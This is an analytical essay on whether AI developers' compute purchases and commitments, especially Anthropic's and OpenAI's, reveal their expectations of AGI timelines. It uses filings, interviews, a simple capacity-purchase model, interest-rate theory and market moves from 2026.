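Headline figures can overstate actual investment, as the last row shows. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 this had become a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

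Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave at short notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future sales, around 1% of what Anthropic has since agreed to buy or lease.

The burden is less extreme when spread over several years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, and it holds $131 billion in cash, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue has to rise by about 60% to match the average annual bill, and by more to cover staff and other costs. That is a demanding target for most businesses, but the company doesn't need AGI to pay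 its bills, because its sales grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, which Mowshowitz counts as a slowdown.

The terms of OpenAI's contracts are mostly secret. AIStockWire, a small tracker that adds contracts at face value, counts $730 billion signed by OpenAI, most with no published cancellation terms (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's known deals would cost $614 billion by 2030 if all of them went ahead (杨, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, 2026). At least $242 billion of the $856 billion plan is therefore not covered by any known contract.

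Adding up different companies' commitments also counts some chips more than once. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Part of that will pay for equipment that Google then rents or sells to Anthropic, and Anthropic counts the same equipment in its own total.

### What a purchase reveals

Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order capacity before it knows how much it can sell. Economists have a standard rule for this situation. One more unit of capacity costs c whatever happens, and brings in revenue r only if customers turn out to want it. A company maximising its expected profit keeps buying until

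chance of needing one more unit = c / r

Suppose demand will be 2, 5 or 20 times today's level, with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, and that AGI is the reason it might be 20 times. Demand then has a 65% chance of being more than twice today's level and a 30% chance of being more than five times. If each unit costs 1, the best amount to buy depends on revenue as follows.

| Revenue per unit | Chance needed to justify a unit | Units bought | Profit if demand only doubles |
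|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 33% | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | 25% | 20 | −12 |

The company holds the same beliefs in every row, yet it buys ten times as much in the last row as in the first. Different beliefs can also produce the same order. A company that earns 1.5 per unit and sees a 60% chance of twentyfold demand, with a 20% chance of each other outcome, would buy 5 units. So would a company that earns 3 per unit and puts the chance of twentyfold demand at 30%. An observer can't tell from the orders alone which company is twice as confident about AGI.

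The risk of ruin also changes how much a company buys. In the last row, the company has a 35% chance of losing 12, and if it can't survive a loss greater than 3, it has to stop at 11 units. A company that can pass its losses to others buys more. In the middle row, suppose lenders and suppliers absorb any loss above 3. The owners' expected profit is then 9.9 if they buy 20 units now and 6.85 if they buy 5, so they buy 20. Their lenders and suppliers can expect to lose 4.55.

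An order from a company that bears its own losses shows that the company sees at least a c/r chance of needing the last unit. To infer from this when the company expects AGI, an outsider has to know its margins, how much it can afford to lose, and how soon it expects AGI to bring in money.

### Why Amodei limits Anthropic's purchases

Amodei described his own decisions in nearly this way in an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had a hunch that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. Dwarkesh Patel asked why, then, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute.

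Amodei answered with the example of Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But nothing could save the company if revenue then reached only $800 billion, if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the geniuses came a year late. He therefore accepted that Anthropic would sometimes be unable to serve all its customers.

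Patel objected that real geniuses would never sit idle. If no drug company wanted to hire them, they could found one, or Anthropic could set them to work on AI research. Amodei replied that discoveries take time to become income. A new drug still needs trials, approval and manufacturing, and research spending brings diminishing returns once it reaches tens of billions of dollars a year. They disagree about the delay between AGI and the revenue from it. If Amodei is right about the delay, a company can expect AGI within two years and still buy as if it were several years off, because its bills fall due before the revenue arrives. Patel is right that the purchases would also suit someone who expects to wait ten years for trillions in value, but this doesn't show that Amodei secretly expects the same.

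In December 2025 Amodei had put the caution in numbers, saying that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. The rule above would have recommended buying more. Serving customers took about 60% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so a company interested only in expected profit would have bought for the 40th percentile of demand. In the first half of 2026 serving took about 15%, which raises the answer to the 85th. (Staying solvent at the 10th percentile isn't quite the same as buying only enough for it, since savings and good margins leave room for more.)

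By the third quarter, revenue was nearly seven times its level at the start of the year, ahead of even the tenfold pace. Because Anthropic had been cautious, it had to ration its service and rent extra compute at short notice, which cost more per unit, according to its filing. Its minimum purchase commitments then rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. Amodei's predicted date hadn't moved much, but revenue per dollar spent on compute of all kinds had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That increase alone would justify much larger orders.

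OpenAI's commitments are larger in proportion to its business. Bernstein's figure of $614 billion for OpenAI is 17 times the revenue the company projected for 2026, while the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030 is about nine times its likely 2026 revenue. If the company that expected general AI sooner committed more relative to its revenue, OpenAI would have the earlier date, but Amodei has been giving earlier dates than Altman for years. Attitudes to risk explain the difference better. OpenAI assumes in its plan that investors will cover a shortfall of $278 billion, so they share the loss if the plan fails.

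Amodei also roughly estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that the amount would about triple each year, to perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, paid over five years, the 2026 capacity would cost $0.5 to $1.1 trillion. That agrees with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who puts this year's total AI capex at a little over $1 trillion in *Dylan Patel* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). For 2028, the same calculation gives $5 to $7.5 trillion, whereas Dylan Patel expects "more than $2 trillion". Amodei was calculating in his head and Dylan Patel's figure is a minimum, but the gap is wide, so the industry isn't yet spending as if the tripling were certain.

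### Other reasons to spend

Companies might build at this rate without expecting AGI soon. Four other explanations are common, and each implies a prediction that would be false if companies were really building because they expected AGI soon.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What a company expecting AGI soon would do |
|---|---|---|
| Present customer demand | Spending follows current sales | Keep buying through a slump in sales |
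| Rivalry | A company cuts back if its rivals do | Keep buying, since it would have the prize to itself |
| Suppliers financing their buyers | Orders shrink when a supplier withdraws its money | Look for the money elsewhere |
| Cheap capital | Orders fall when borrowing costs rise | Pay the higher rate |

Present demand explains the cloud companies' spending well. In the third quarter of 2026, sales at Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud sales rose 103% to $30.7 billion and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. That would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten, which is an optimistic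 forecast but doesn't depend on AI that can do everyone's job. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's latest results. Demand explains less of what AI developers do, since they lose or delay sales to keep chips for research.

The effect of rivalry on spending is harder to isolate, because no leading company has yet cut its spending and shown how the others would respond. A few statements hint that rivalry matters. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year brings much more than buying $300 billion, Dwarkesh Patel replied that it does if a competitor is buying $1 trillion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will invite outside evaluators in on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's prospectus also claims that the company will lose to its competitors unless its AI learns to improve AI. A prospectus deserves more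 weight than an interview, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. But this claim is about competition, and a company can feel forced to compete without knowing how far off general AI is.

Supplier financing has grown large. Anthropic may receive financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia expects AI laboratories that rely on its balance sheet to provide "roughly a quarter of our business next year", as Duprey reports. Such deals make orders weaker evidence of the buyer's beliefs because the buyer has less to lose, as in the example of the owners who could lose only 3. A supplier with a high margin can also profit from lending even if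 the buyer repays only part of the loan. If a chip costs 30 to make and sells for 100, the supplier can lend the full price and come out ahead as long as it gets more than 30 back.

Yet OpenAI's plans don't fit this explanation. Between February and July 2026, OpenAI raised its projected compute spending by 43%, even though Nvidia had cut most of its planned investment. Other suppliers may have filled the gap, however.

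Events in autumn 2026 tested the last explanation, **cheap capital**. American interest rates had risen late in the summer and the four large companies had run short of spare cash, yet in October they kept their spending plans for the year almost unchanged and promised more for 2027. The only cut was $5 billion at Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers. Higher rates had already limited how much CoreWeave, Nebius and other smaller companies that rent out AI chips could borrow. Cheap capital therefore seems to matter more to smaller companies than to the four large ones. But the October plans came before the worst of the fall in share prices, so the companies' guidance in early 2027 will be a better test.

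### Moving compute from customers to research

How a company uses its compute may reveal more about its expected timelines than how much it buys. In August 2026 Dylan Patel and Dwarkesh Patel discussed a shift "from inference to training", as Dwarkesh Patel's summary puts it, as recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) draws near. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of capacity costs $10 to $15 million a year and has earned Anthropic as much as $50 million when used to serve customers. A megawatt used this way can therefore pay for itself and for another two to four megawatts of research. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's compute because they earn more from each chip and can outbid other users. About a third of the capacity coming online in 2026 was already for them.

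Anthropic's accounts show the shift.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

These figures refute the earlier estimate, based on 2025 ratios, that customers would take most of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. They also contradict Amodei's statement in the interview that when demand exceeds expectations, "research gets squeezed". Demand in 2026 far exceeded expectations, but research took a larger share of compute than before.

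Anthropic was turning away business worth several times the cost of the chips, so it must have valued the research at least as highly. This is the spending evidence that best fits a belief in fast progress. Present demand can't explain the choice, because it would favour serving customers, but rivalry can. As Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei, a laboratory that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins to a competitor with a better model. Such a company has to spend heavily on research even if it thinks AGI is twenty years away. The accounting category is also broad, covering Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff as well as training.

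### What bond and share prices imply

Investors have money at stake too, and some economists have tried to read their expectations of AGI from interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the method in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, and the interest rate after inflation rises. In a standard model it is roughly

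real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that jumps. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Amodei told the podcast that AI might bring growth of 10 to 20% a year. If investors were sure of 10% growth over the life of a bond, the rate would be 11%, and if they gave it a one-in-four chance it would still be about 5%. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from much lower long-term rates that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within thirty years. They also found that, across countries, higher expected growth does go with higher real rates, a link that some earlier research had questioned.

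There are good reasons to doubt that this settles much. The gains from AGI might go to a small number of owners, in which case most savers wouldn't expect to be richer. People who fear losing their jobs to AI would save more, pushing rates down. Even an investor who is certain the market is wrong can't easily profit, because someone who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect. Rates also move for many other reasons, including government debt and, lately, borrowing by AI companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The rise in rates that summer could therefore reflect the construction boom instead of investors' hopes for what it will produce. The rise was also small compared with what the formula implies. In November investors were expecting increases of a quarter of a point.

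In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell in the following weeks. Under the same theory, this means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. But there have been few such releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks.

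Share prices fell sharply in autumn 2026, after the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day, and Nvidia dropped 9%. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report, names the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections as the immediate cause, because investors thought it might stall the construction of data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. The price of insuring against a default by CoreWeave reached a record.

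The S&P 500 lost 3.1% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.8% in November, despite a recovery in the last week (Asianet Newsable, *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*). Nvidia fell 25%, but five of the seven largest technology companies gained, Amazon the most (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Won November Among the Magnificent 7 Stocks. Nvidia Lost 25%*). Nvidia lost another 7% on 4 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*).

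The fall in equipment sellers' shares seems to reflect worry about permits, debt, and whether chip sellers can keep their margins. If investors had only decided that AGI was further away, shares in the companies spending most on it should have fallen too. Nvidia also lost its founder as chief executive during the month. Share prices depend as much on who will keep the profits as on when the technology comes, and cheap AGI built by many competing companies could be very bad for Nvidia's shareholders. The fall is therefore weak evidence about timelines, but it matters for the pace of progress because companies that need outside money will find it harder to buy compute.

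### Checking a date against a spending plan

A reader can use the following steps to check whether a company is spending as if it believed its own forecast, with OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as the example.

1. **Remove what the company can drop.** Of the $856 billion that OpenAI projects, known contracts account for at most $614 billion, and some of those may allow cancellation.
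2. **Compare the delivery dates with the predicted date.** Bernstein expects the annual cost of OpenAI's contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031. Compute that arrives then can serve customers or run automated researchers, but it can't help to build one by 2028.
3. **Divide the cost by the revenue.** OpenAI's forecast has each dollar of compute bringing in 98 cents through 2030. On those numbers the spending pays off only if research done before 2030 earns money afterwards, so the plan does imply confidence in the 2030s.
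4. **Find out who loses if the forecast is wrong.** The more of the loss that falls on investors, lenders and suppliers, the less an order reveals about the beliefs of the company that placed it.
5. **Look at what changed when the plan changed.** If orders rise while the predicted date stays put, as they did at Anthropic in 2026, margins or financing probably explain the increase.
6. **Move the date back by ten years.** If the company would still want most of the same data centres, the plan is poor evidence for the earlier date. Amazon's plan passes this test easily, since it needs only continued growth in cloud computing. OpenAI's is harder to justify with a later date, but a company that reached its forecast of $350 billion in annual revenue could use most of that capacity without an automated researcher.
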